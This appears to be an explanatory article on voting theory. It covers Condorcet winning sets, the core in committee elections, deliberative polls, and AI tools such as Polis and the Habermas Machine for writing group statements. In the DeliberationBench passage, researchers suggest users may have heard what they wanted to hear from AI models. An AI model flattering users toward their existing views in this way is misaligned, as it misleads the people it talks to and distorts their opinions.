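2. Draw five options from this lottery. Call a voter "covered" if every option they prefer to all five is high for them. A single draw covers a voter if it falls in the top 33.1 per cent of the lottery, as that voter ranks it. The chance that all five draws miss is at most 0.669⁵, or 13.4 per cent. Some set of five must do at least as well as the average, and so leave at most 13.4 per cent of voters uncovered.
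3. Anyone who prefers an outside option to the whole set is either uncovered or finds that option high. These people make up at most 13.4 + 33.1 = 46.5 per cent of voters, which is less than half.

The same calculation for a set of four gives 52.8 per cent, which is slightly too high. The table compares this method's guarantees with the worst cases researchers have constructed. Each figure is the share of voters who prefer one outside option to the whole set.

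| Size of the set | Worst cases come arbitrarily close to | Some set always keeps the share to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 46.5% |

Nobody knows whether three options are always enough or four are sometimes needed. Charikar and colleagues conjectured that no cases are worse than the worst ones in the middle column. If so, three would be enough, but only just. In *MILP the Gap*, Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) described the question as still open in October 2026. Their computer search proved that three are enough for any number of voters when there are eight options or fewer. The research group Epoch AI includes the *Condorcet Winning Sets* problem, which is to find a profile that needs four, in its collection of unsolved problems.

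Some special cases are easier. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) credits Alexandra Lassota and colleagues with a proof that four answers are enough when people and options are points on a map and distance follows a street grid. In *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (2026), Colinot and Newman proved that the general question is equivalent to one about networks of arrows, which gives mathematicians another way to approach it.

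A Condorcet winning set is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. In the original town, the shops and the park form one because only 25 residents prefer the square to both, even though the square beats each of them head to head. Under the definition, a person is content if they like at least one member of the set better than the outside option. This makes more sense for a menu, where everyone orders their own dish, than for a decision where everybody has to live with the whole list. Song and colleagues also find the definition hard to justify in many applications, and propose an adjustable version in which a person can object to a set without preferring the outside option to every member.

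### Representing groups in proportion

A list of answers can satisfy a majority and include nothing that anyone else wants. Suppose the town is choosing five events for a summer festival, and residents approve as many as they like. Sixty residents approve all the sporting events and nothing else, and 40 approve all the concerts and nothing else. If the five events with the most approvals win, the festival has five sporting events and no concerts.

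The *core* rules out such results. If *n* people are choosing *k* options, every *n*/*k* people are entitled to one place on the list. A group can block a list if it can propose a set of options, no larger than its share of the places, in which every member approves more options than in the original list. A list is in the core if no group can block it.

In the festival, every group of 20 residents has a claim to one event. The 40 concert-goers can block the all-sport programme by naming two concerts, since each would then have two events they like instead of none. No group can block a programme of three sporting events and two concerts, because the 60 sports fans already have the three events they can claim and the concert-goers have their two.

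Most groups don't divide so neatly, and people's approvals overlap in complicated ways. Researchers defined the core for such elections in 2017, but they didn't know whether it always contained a list. Every established voting rule sometimes picked a list outside the core. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that a list in the core always exists in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. Earlier that year, in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, they had proved this only for groups with at most seven different ballots.

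### How the proof works

The new rule builds on *proportional approval voting*, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each person gives a list 1 point for the first option they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the list with the most points wins. Because each additional option adds fewer points, a large group is stopped from taking every place. At the festival, three sporting events and two concerts score 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 40 × (1 + 1/2) = 170, while four sporting events and one concert score 165.

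An example from Becker and colleagues shows where Thiele's rule goes wrong. A book club of four people is choosing eight books. Ivan and Joan both approve books 1 and 2. Ivan also approves book 3, and Joan also approves book 4. Kofi and Lena both approve books 5 to 10. One of the lists that tie for the most points has books 1 and 2 and all six of Kofi and Lena's. But Ivan and Joan can block this list, because they are half of the club and so have a claim to four books, and books 1 to 4 would give each of them three they like instead of two.

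Replacing book 10 with book 3 solves the problem, because Ivan then has three books and gains nothing from the set that he and Joan could name. Both lists get the same number of points under Thiele's rule, so it can't be used to choose between them, but a system of payments can.

Give each person 1 unit of money and call *n*/*k* the quota, which here is 4/8 = 0.5. A list is in the core if people can divide their money so that four conditions hold:

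- Each person splits their unit between books on the list that they approve and a reserve that they keep.
- Nobody pays more for any one book than they keep in reserve.
- For each book left off the list, the people who approve it have less than the quota in reserve between them.
- No book on the list receives more than the quota.

These payments meet the conditions for the list with book 3:

| | Reserve | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Each of books 5–9 |
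|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | |
| Joan | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | | |
| Kofi | 0.17 | | | | 0.17 |
| Lena | 0.17 | | | | 0.17 |
| Book's total | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Only Joan approves book 4, and her reserve is 0.40. Kofi and Lena approve book 10 and have 0.33 between them. Both amounts are below 0.5.

To see why such payments protect a list, suppose a group tries to block it. Let each member pay for the books they approve in the group's proposed set. They pay the same as before for a book already on the list, and their whole reserve for a new one. Each member approves more books in the proposed set than on the list, so they gain at least one more book than they lose. A member's reserve is at least as large as any payment they made before, so each member pays at least 1 unit in total. But no book receives more than the quota, and the new ones receive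 less. The group's total is therefore less than the quota times the number of books it proposed, so the group is too small to claim that many.

We still need to show that some list always has such payments. Thiele's rule in effect has each person split their money evenly between their books and their reserve. In the blocked list, Ivan and Joan would each pay 1/3 for book 1, which would then receive 2/3 and break the fourth condition. The *harmonic entropy rule* allows uneven splits. Among all combinations of a list and a set of payments that meet the first, second and fourth conditions, it picks the one with the highest score.

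A person who splits their money evenly scores the same as under Thiele's rule, and uneven splits score less. The exact score comes from an operation that Becker and colleagues name after Robin Hood. It adds one more payment by taking money from the largest amounts until they and the new payment are equal. For example, amounts of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become 5/18, 5/18, 1/6 and 5/18. The score is defined so that each step raises it by the largest amount before the step, here 1/2. Repeating the operation eventually gives an even split, whose score is known, and working backwards gives the original split a score of about 1.30, compared with 1.5 for three equal amounts.

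The last part of the proof is a swap. Suppose the highest-scoring list of eight books breaks the third condition, so that the people who approve some missing book have at least 0.5 in reserve. Adding that book adds each supporter's reserve to their score, which raises the total score by at least 0.5.

The list now has nine books and one has to go. Suppose people spend their reserves on books that are still below the quota. The club has only 4 units of money, so the book that receives the least gets at most 4/9, or about 0.44. If the club drops that book, its supporters can keep what they paid as their new reserve, and the score falls by at most 4/9. The swap has therefore raised the score, which is impossible if the score was already the highest. The argument works for any group, because *n*/(*k* + 1) is always less than *n*/*k*.

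It also gives a practical method. Finding the highest-scoring list is NP-hard, but a computer can start with any list and swap answers until no swap raises the score by more than a small amount. This takes a manageable number of steps, and the resulting list is in the core.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found both the rule and the proof in what Becker and colleagues call a "lengthy interactive session". The researchers had set out to find lists only close to the core, and repeated prompts for better results led the model to the new approach. They suggested aiming for a stronger property than the core, then checked and rewrote the proofs. The proof checker Lean has also verified the core theorem. According to Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Peters doubts the team would have found the proof without the model, but the model doesn't seem able to solve the problem from a simple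 prompt.

### Why ranked ballots are harder

With ranked ballots, a list in the core may not exist. Researchers usually assume here that people judge a list by the member they like best, so a group can claim one place for an option if all its members prefer that option to everything on the list. Suppose six people are choosing three of six options:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D > E > F |
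| 2 | B > C > A > E > F > D |
| 3 | C > A > B > F > D > E |
| 4 | D > E > F > A > B > C |
| 5 | E > F > D > B > C > A |
| 6 | F > D > E > C > A > B |

Any two people have a claim to one of the three places. Any list has at most one option from A, B and C or at most one from D, E and F. If A is the only one of the first three on the list, persons 2 and 3 both prefer C to everything on it, so they can block it. Two people can also block a list with only B or only C, because the first three people's preferences form a cycle. If the list has none of A, B and C, all three people can block it. The same argument applies to the other half of the table.

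An approval ballot can't record a cycle like this because it sorts the options into only two groups. The core is achievable with approval ballots partly because they leave out information.

Rankings still allow a weaker guarantee than the core, which would require that less than 1/*k* of people prefer any one outside option to everything on a list of *k* options. Zilberstein and colleagues report that some list always keeps that share to about 4.91/*k*. To keep it to 10 per cent, 50 options are always enough, but 18 sometimes are not.

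### Slates of statements written by a model

All of these methods need a fixed set of options, but when people give their opinions in their own words, the options are all the statements that anyone could write. In 2023 Sara Fish and colleagues proposed *generative social choice*, which uses a language model to search these statements. The model writes statements that a given group of people should agree with, and it predicts from each person's own words how highly they would rate a statement.

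Suppose the town wants five statements to represent 100 residents, so that each statement stands for 20 people. The process looks for a statement and a group of 20 residents such that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 residents aside and repeats the search among the other 80.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, there can't be 20 residents who would all rate some missing statement at least 5 out of 6 but who each ended up with a statement they rate below 5. Suppose there were. When the process set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen a statement that 20 people rate 5 or more, and it would not have given that person one they rate lower. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions, and it is weaker than the core because it applies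 only to people who share a single statement.

Fish and her colleagues tried the process on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. It produced a slate of five statements, and most of the 100 Americans who judged the slate felt well represented. A later version by Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia limits the slate's total length rather than the number of statements, and still offers a weaker guarantee when the model makes mistakes.

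People who read such a slate need to know how it was built. If 60 residents hold the same view, three of the five statements may express it in slightly different words. A reader who mistakes the slate for a list of the town's five main opinions would then miss that one opinion has a majority.

### Describing a group and deciding for it

A slate can represent everyone and still leave the group without a decision. The town has only one site, and a slate with one statement each in favour of shops, a square and a park would add little to what residents had learned from the poll.

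Sometimes the group doesn't need to settle on one answer. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) mentions a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that objections like those in the core could help developers decide when to build several AI systems for different groups of people instead of one for everybody. This works for chatbots, where one person's choice of system need not affect anyone else's, but not for a law or a building, which the whole group has to share.

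A group can also use a slate to narrow hundreds of proposals to a few, then vote on those. But a slate designed to include everyone's favourite can leave out the compromise. If the town shortlisted only the shops and the park, which together form a Condorcet winning set, the square would not reach the final vote.

Asking people which options they approve of helps if they include their compromises. Suppose each resident approves their first and second choices. If the shortlist is the shops and the park, everyone approves exactly one of the two. If it is the shops and the square, 65 residents approve both and the other 35 approve one. Both shortlists are in the core, so choosing from the core doesn't guarantee the square a place. But Becker and colleagues prove that their rule never picks a list if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The rule therefore rejects the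 shops and the park. Any other pair includes the square, which would beat either rival in the final vote.

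## What discussion before the vote changes

Voting rules combine people's opinions as they are. Many political theorists would rather have people talk first. In 1986 Jon Elster described the most hopeful version of this idea, in which debate replaces selfish or mistaken preferences with informed ones until everyone agrees and no voting rule is needed.

Large groups almost never become unanimous. But as Christian List points out, a group doesn't need unanimity to escape Condorcet's and Arrow's problems. Discussion could help in more modest ways:

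- People may change their preferences after learning the facts or hearing how a plan affects others.
- They may go on disagreeing but come to share a view of what the dispute is about, which brings their preferences closer to single-peaked.
- They may show how strongly they feel, which rankings leave out.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

In the town's majority cycle, all 32 park supporters ranked the square last. Suppose discussion leads residents to see the choice as how much of the site to build on, with the square halfway between the shops and the park. If 18 of those 32 now rank the square second, the cycle disappears, because the square beats the shops by 51 to 49 and the park by 68 to 32. Nobody's first choice has changed, so a simple poll would still pick the shops.

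People discussing electricity may come to agree that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They can still disagree about whether cost or clean air matters more, but nobody who sees the choice this way will rank gas last. Political theorists call this kind of shared view *meta-agreement*.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in nine *deliberative polls*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send its members balanced briefing material. Participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small, randomly assigned groups and questioning panels of competing experts. Moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and don't push the groups towards agreement.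 At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

The participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues. To measure how close their rankings were to single-peaked, List and colleagues looked for the line of options that fits the most people:

S = m/n,

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. In the town's cycle, the best line has the square in the middle and fits 68 of the 100 residents, so S is 0.68. After the 18 park supporters change their rankings, it is 0.86. Each ranking of three options fits two of the three possible lines, so S can't fall below two thirds unless some people rank options as tied. With four options, the minimum is one third.

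| Issues | Public attention beforehand | Average S before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six on Texas electricity policy, one on tax sharing between towns around New Haven | Low | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Three on goals for Texas electricity | Moderate | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | High | 0.751 | −0.006 |

S rose most on tax sharing, from 0.515 to 0.803, where the options had a natural order from no sharing to compulsory sharing. On the three prominent issues, people had probably settled on a way of seeing the choice before they arrived. These issues also had fewer options, which raises the minimum value of S, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this.

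On nine of the 13 issues, two participants picked at random were less likely to share a first choice after discussion than before it.

The effect on the winning option is harder to interpret. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so there was no cycle for the discussion to remove. In the data List and colleagues report, the Condorcet winner also had the most first choices every time, so a simple poll would have found it in each case.

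On eight issues, the Condorcet winner changed after the discussion. In Australia, 170 participants initially favoured a directly elected president and 69 favoured one appointed by parliament. Afterwards, 67 favoured direct election and 209 favoured appointment. On these issues, a poll taken before the discussion would have missed the later winner because people changed their minds, not because it counted only first choices. The study did not measure welfare, so it cannot show whether the new winners were better, but on the issues with usable knowledge questions, participants' average share of correct answers rose by 22 percentage points.

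### Frames, conformity and rare cycles

One objection is that participants may copy a framing of the issue from politicians or the organisers. List and colleagues reply that S rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end, and by 0.052 among the rest. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half started with tax sharing. Each half's preferences on tax sharing became more single-peaked mainly during the part of the weekend when they discussed it, so reading the briefing at home can't explain most of the change.

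This is good evidence against thoughtless copying, but it doesn't rule out influence by the organisers. The participants who learned the most may also have absorbed the most from the briefing, and the discussions included sessions with experts the organisers invited. A stronger test would give each sample a briefing that frames the same options differently.

Conformity could also make preferences more orderly, so fewer cycles do not prove that people have reasoned well. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) describes a simulation in which voters repeatedly adjust their rankings to match the majority among people with similar views. When voters respond to a wide enough range of people, cycles become rarer, but fewer distinct rankings remain.

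*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined conformity in two large online deliberative polls with nearly 8,000 people in total. If everyone just drifts towards the middle, the person most in favour of a proposal before the discussion will still be most in favour after it. The researchers therefore measured how well people kept their order from one survey to the next. People who took part in the discussions changed places more than people who only answered the surveys, on 97 per cent of questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. The spread of the participants' opinions grew on some questions and shrank on others.

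This rules out a uniform drift towards the middle, but people may still have conformed within their small groups. If each group moves towards its own average, people in different groups will change places too. Transcripts from a third event, with 116 groups, provide some evidence that reasons matter. Groups moved towards the positions their members expressed, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views with examples or anecdotes. New information did not strengthen the link in the same way. These are only correlations, because the event had no comparison group.

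A more basic objection is that cycles were already rare, so preventing them achieves little. List and colleagues answer that a shared line has other benefits: it makes the debate clearer, lets people see the winner as a compromise at the median, and, if the group chooses the median voter's favourite, removes the incentive to vote tactically. Riker accepted that a common view of the issue would prevent cycles, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without getting much public attention.

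For national elections, the objection still seems right to me as far as cycles go.

Discussion may be more useful to clubs and committees with long lists of options, since about a quarter of the internet polls had no Condorcet winner, though the deliberative polls didn't test groups like these. But *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions* (Lorenz and Neumann, 2018) cites evidence that discussion sometimes polarises views, and that it brings them closer mostly on questions of fact rather than value.

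### Pairs who disagree

Discussion can improve a group's choice even if nobody changes their mind, as long as it shows how strongly people feel. Munagala and colleagues study this in the spatial model, where the farther an option is from a person, the less it suits them. With two options, their method pairs people who disagree until one side runs out. Each pair backs the option with the lower total distance from its two members. Each person then gets one vote for their own preference, and each pair gets one extra vote for the option it backs.

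In the earlier example, sites A and B were 2 kilometres apart. Fifty people lived at B and 50 lived almost midway, slightly closer to A, so the vote was tied, even though choosing A would make the total distance to the site about three times as long. Suppose each person at B talks to someone near the midpoint, and both then vote for the site with the smaller combined distance. That distance is about 1 kilometre for B and 3 for A, so all 50 pairs back B, which wins by 100 votes to 0.

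This method lowers the worst-case ratio for two options from 3 to 2. Let W be the winner, O the other option and D the distance between them. Let w be the share of people who prefer W, and p the number of pairs that back W divided by the number of people.

1. W's average cost exceeds O's by at most (1 − w − p)D. People who prefer O pay at most D more for W, but a pair that backs W pays no more for W than for O in total.
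2. O's average cost is at least (w + p)D/2. Everyone who prefers W lives at least D/2 from O. The two members of a pair that backs W are at least D from O between them, which adds another D/2 for each such pair.
3. The ratio of W's cost to O's is therefore at most 2/(w + p) − 1. This is the earlier formula for a vote without discussion, with w + p in place of w.
4. W can win only if w + p is at least 2/3. Suppose W's supporters are no more than half of the group, so that all of them are in pairs. Then w − p pairs back O, and W needs w + p ≥ (1 − w) + (w − p), which means p ≥ (1 − w)/2. Since p can't exceed w, w is at least 1/3, and w + p is at least (1 + w)/2, or 2/3. A similar calculation covers winners with majority support.
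5. Putting 2/3 into the formula gives 2.

No rule that always names one option can do better with this information. Suppose A and B are 2 kilometres apart, two people vote for A and one votes for B, and any pair who disagree back B. The first two may live at A and the third at B, in which case each disagreeing pair is tied and the tie goes to B. The group's total distance is then 2 kilometres to A and 4 to B. If the first two instead live midway between A and B, the total is 4 kilometres to A and 2 to B. The votes and the pairs' choices are the same in both cases, so any such rule must pick the option with twice the total distance in one of them.

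### Small groups and long lists

Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) consider longer lists of options in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*. In their model, random groups compare two options at a time, and each group backs the option with the lower total distance from its members. The winner under the Copeland rule is the option that wins the most of these contests.

| Method | Guaranteed worst-case cost ratio |
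|---|---|
| Copeland, no discussion | 5 |
| Copeland, random groups of two | 4.41 |
| Copeland, random groups of three | 2.78 |
| Pairs who disagree, with a more elaborate counting rule | 3 |
| Best rule using full rankings, no discussion | 3 |

Discussions between people who disagree work better than discussions between random pairs, but they only match what full rankings can achieve without any discussion. They do require less of each person than full rankings. In a large population, only a sample of people has to take part, and hardly any of them have to compare more than two options or join more than one discussion.

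Groups of three do better than any rule that always names one option from rankings alone. In theory, larger groups do better still, and the amount by which their score exceeds a perfect 1 is roughly inversely proportional to group size. But Goel and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which conformity begins in groups of about five, and research on organisations that found people become less candid in groups of more than eight.

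Discussion lowers the worst case only if the groups compare the same pairs of options. If each group names its favourite from the whole list, the worst case stays at 3, however the votes are counted. Suppose everyone lives slightly more than 1 kilometre from a central site, and every possible small group has its own site that is 1 kilometre from its members and 3 kilometres from everyone else. Each group names its own site, so no group proposes the central one, even though the other sites are almost three times as far from people on average.

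All these guarantees assume that groups report honestly and weigh their members' feelings accurately. In the vote on late opening, each of the 49 neighbours could talk to a resident who wants the shops open. If all 49 pairs agreed that the neighbour had more at stake, late opening would lose by 98 to 51. If the other residents exaggerated or argued better, and won over every pair, it would pass by 100 to 49. Goel and colleagues also model groups whose choices depend partly on chance, and find that the guarantees weaken as strength of feeling influences the outcome less.

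### Voters who consider other people

Discussion might also lead people to give more weight to one another's interests. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, assume that a voter ranks options by

(1 − γ) × the voter's own utility + γ × the average utility of everyone,

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the voter's public spirit.

Suppose the 51 residents value late opening at 1 and the current hours at 0, while the 49 neighbours value the current hours at 10 and late opening at 0. The average utility is 0.51 for late opening and 4.9 for the current hours. If γ is 0.2, each of the 51 residents scores late opening at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.90 and the current hours at 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98. Everyone then votes for the current hours, even though the 51 residents still care mostly about themselves.

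The general result is that if a share w of voters rank X above Y, Y's welfare is at most

(1 − γ)/(γw) + 1

times X's. Anyone who ranks X above a much more valuable Y must get enough from X personally to outweigh the difference in the averages, so X can't be nearly worthless. For plurality rule with m options, w may be as low as 1/m, which gives a limit of m(1 − γ)/γ + 1. Copeland's limit is (2(1 − γ)/γ + 1)², however many options there are. If γ is 1/2, plurality's limit is 4 with three options and Copeland's is 9, but Copeland has the better guarantee once there are more than eight options.

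Earlier limits on distortion required assumptions about utilities, such as that each person's add up to 1. The new limits instead require every voter to have at least the stated level of public spirit and to know how much the options matter to others. Flanigan and colleagues show that the limits worsen gradually as voters misjudge how much the options matter to others, and cite studies in which discussion increased public spirit. They also prove that under any reasonable rule except dictatorship, more public spirit can sometimes lead to a winner with lower welfare.

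### AI in preparation and discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can help people prepare for a discussion. Their trial included 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each participant read about one policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and the other side's thinking. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group, the chatbot took no part in the discussion.

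The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to find agreement. It measures how people talk, whereas changes in their stance measure where they end up. The two gave different results:

| Outcome | What it measures | Chatbot compared with video |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse Quality Index | Quality of the talk | Higher by 0.31 standard deviations |
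| Understanding of opponents' reasons, before the discussion | Attitude to the other side | Higher by 0.16 standard deviations |
| The same, after the discussion | Attitude to the other side | No significant difference |
| Total change in stance on a seven-point scale | Resulting views | 0.73 points against 0.79, no significant difference |

An effect of this size means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

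Google's AI model Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so messages could have scored higher partly for using a style that the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scoring against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

The chatbot affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them. Before the discussion, 30 per cent of chatbot users had changed their stance, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. The video viewers then changed their opinions more during the discussion. Opinions within groups also drew closer during the discussion, by 0.56 points after the chatbot and 0.37 after the video. But each participant rated only one policy, so the trial can't show whether better discussion helps a group choose better among several options.

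*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some discussed policy, while a control group discussed travel. The policy conversations covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls, while the control group showed no such pattern.

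The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the deliberative polls but did not narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may have heard what they wanted to hear more often from the models than they would have from a human opponent, but the study did not test this explanation.

The benchmark compares resulting views, so a model could match the polls' average shifts in opinion without people having to answer someone who disagrees. Any bias in the polls also affects the benchmark, since the polls' organisers choose the experts and the briefing material. Participants rated conversations with some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, but the models' effects on their opinions did not differ significantly overall.

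## How AI tools choose a statement for a group

A group sometimes needs a text rather than just a decision, such as a reply to a consultation or a summary of a citizens' assembly's views. Several AI tools now produce a *group statement*, a text offered as the group's shared position. If a tool collects everyone's ranking of a fixed list of texts and always returns one of them, it is a voting rule, and the limits on voting rules apply to it. Majority preferences among three texts can cycle, somebody may gain by submitting a false ranking, and the chosen text can produce far less welfare than the best one on the list.

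Unlike a poll with a fixed list of options, these tools have participants or a language model write the options along the way. The town offered its residents shops, a square or a park. With these tools, a square with a few kiosks could also become an option, even if no official had thought of it. But nobody can rank every text that anyone could write, so the result depends on which texts people see as well as on the rule for choosing among them.

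### Approval across groups

In one approach, the participants write the statements themselves. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source website where people answer a question by submitting short statements. Other participants see these one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. Taiwan used the website to debate the regulation of Uber, among other issues.

The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike lie close together, and divides the people on the map into two to five groups.

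Each statement gets a score for agreement across the groups:

score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote).

The added 1 and 2 set each fraction to one half before anyone has voted. Suppose the software has sorted 100 residents into a group of 70 and a group of 30, and all of them vote on three statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 70 | Agree, group of 30 | Total | Polis score | Lowest approval rate |
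|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 6 | 69 | 64/72 × 7/32 = 0.19 | 20% |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 60 | 43/72 × 19/32 = 0.35 | 60% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 31/72 × 31/32 = 0.42 | 43% |

Statement 1 has the most support overall but the lowest score, because most of the smaller group reject it. Multiplying is meant to have this effect. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low, however popular it is with other groups.

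The last column shows the measure used by Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh usually uses predefined groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. It would rank statement 2 first. Polis ranks statement 3 first, although fewer than half of the larger group agree with that statement. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. For a given total number of supporters, multiplying, as Polis does, favours equal numbers from each group, while taking the minimum, as Remesh does, favours equal percentages.

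They object that both platforms rely on a single division into groups. Suppose 50 of 100 people agree with a statement. If the software divides people by their views on traffic, each group of 50 might contain 25 supporters, for a score of about 0.25. If it divides them by their views on rent, one group might contain all 50 supporters, and the score would be close to 0.

The groups come from the votes on all the statements, so votes on a third statement can change which of two others ranks higher. Ranking the statements by number of agreements would avoid this, but statement 1 would rank first again.

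Blair and colleagues' alternative uses many divisions. Every statement splits people into those who approve it and those who don't, and they average a statement's performance over all these splits. One version, *pairwise disagreement*, amounts to comparing every two supporters of a statement and working out how often they vote differently:

score of x is proportional to the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs i, j who approve x,

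where d(i, j) is the share of statements on which i and j disagree. A statement does well if it has many supporters who agree on little else. In tests on French election ballots and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, Blair and colleagues found that such measures changed less than Polis's score when votes were missing.

### How the Habermas Machine works

In Polis, somebody has to think of the compromise and type it in. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, has language models write the statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who never talked to each other directly. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the process went as follows:

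1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and usually their reasons.
2. One language model read all the opinions and wrote a batch of candidate statements.
3. A second model estimated, from each person's paragraph, how much that person would agree with each candidate. This produced a *predicted ballot* for everyone, a ranking that the person had not yet given.
4. The Schulze rule picked a winner from the predicted ballots.
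5. The participants ranked several of these winners themselves, and the Schulze rule chose one from their real rankings.
6. Each person privately criticised the chosen statement. The system used the criticisms to write new candidates and ran both elections again.
7. The participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), each simulated election had 16 candidates, and four winners went to the participants.

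The *Schulze rule* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If majorities cycle, it compares chains of head-to-head wins. For example, if X beats Z and Z beats Y, those wins form a chain from X to Y. A chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its weakest win. X finishes above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

In the town's majority cycle, the shops beat the square with 67 votes, the square beat the park with 68, and the park beat the shops with 65:

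| Pair | Strongest chain from first to second | Strongest chain back | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, square | Direct: 67 | Square, park, shops: 65 | Shops |
| Square, park | Direct: 68 | Park, shops, square: 65 | Square |
| Shops, park | Shops, square, park: 67 | Direct: 65 | Shops |

The shops win. With three options, the rule in effect discards the narrowest of the three majorities, here the 65 people who prefer the park to the shops.

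Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that is independent of clones, because a model that writes many drafts from the same five paragraphs will produce some that are nearly identical. However, the Schulze method guarantees this independence only for exact clones, and two drafts that differ by a sentence rarely qualify.

### The 2024 experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and a language model, Chinchilla, that is now several generations old. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the others, earning a cash bonus each time the group preferred the mediator's statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but they still got more endorsement after an adjustment for length. The mediators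 were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with professional mediators.

Criticism improved the statements. In three further samples totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into the revision. To check, the researchers tested another 50 groups in which everybody wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a system without access to the criticisms. The groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

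People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change.

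The researchers placed each text on a scale between the two sides of the issue to see whose views the statements reflected. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. But participants moved more often towards the side that began in the majority, which gained supporters in about 30 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for the minority.

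A final test, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, covered nine public issues. On about five of them, opinions in separate groups shifted in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit didn't change.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election, meaning the predicted ballots and the voting rule, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. Writing a fluent compromise was easier, and much of the benefit came from discarding drafts that some members would have disliked. The researchers tested the election as a whole, so the result does not show that Schulze works better than another voting rule.

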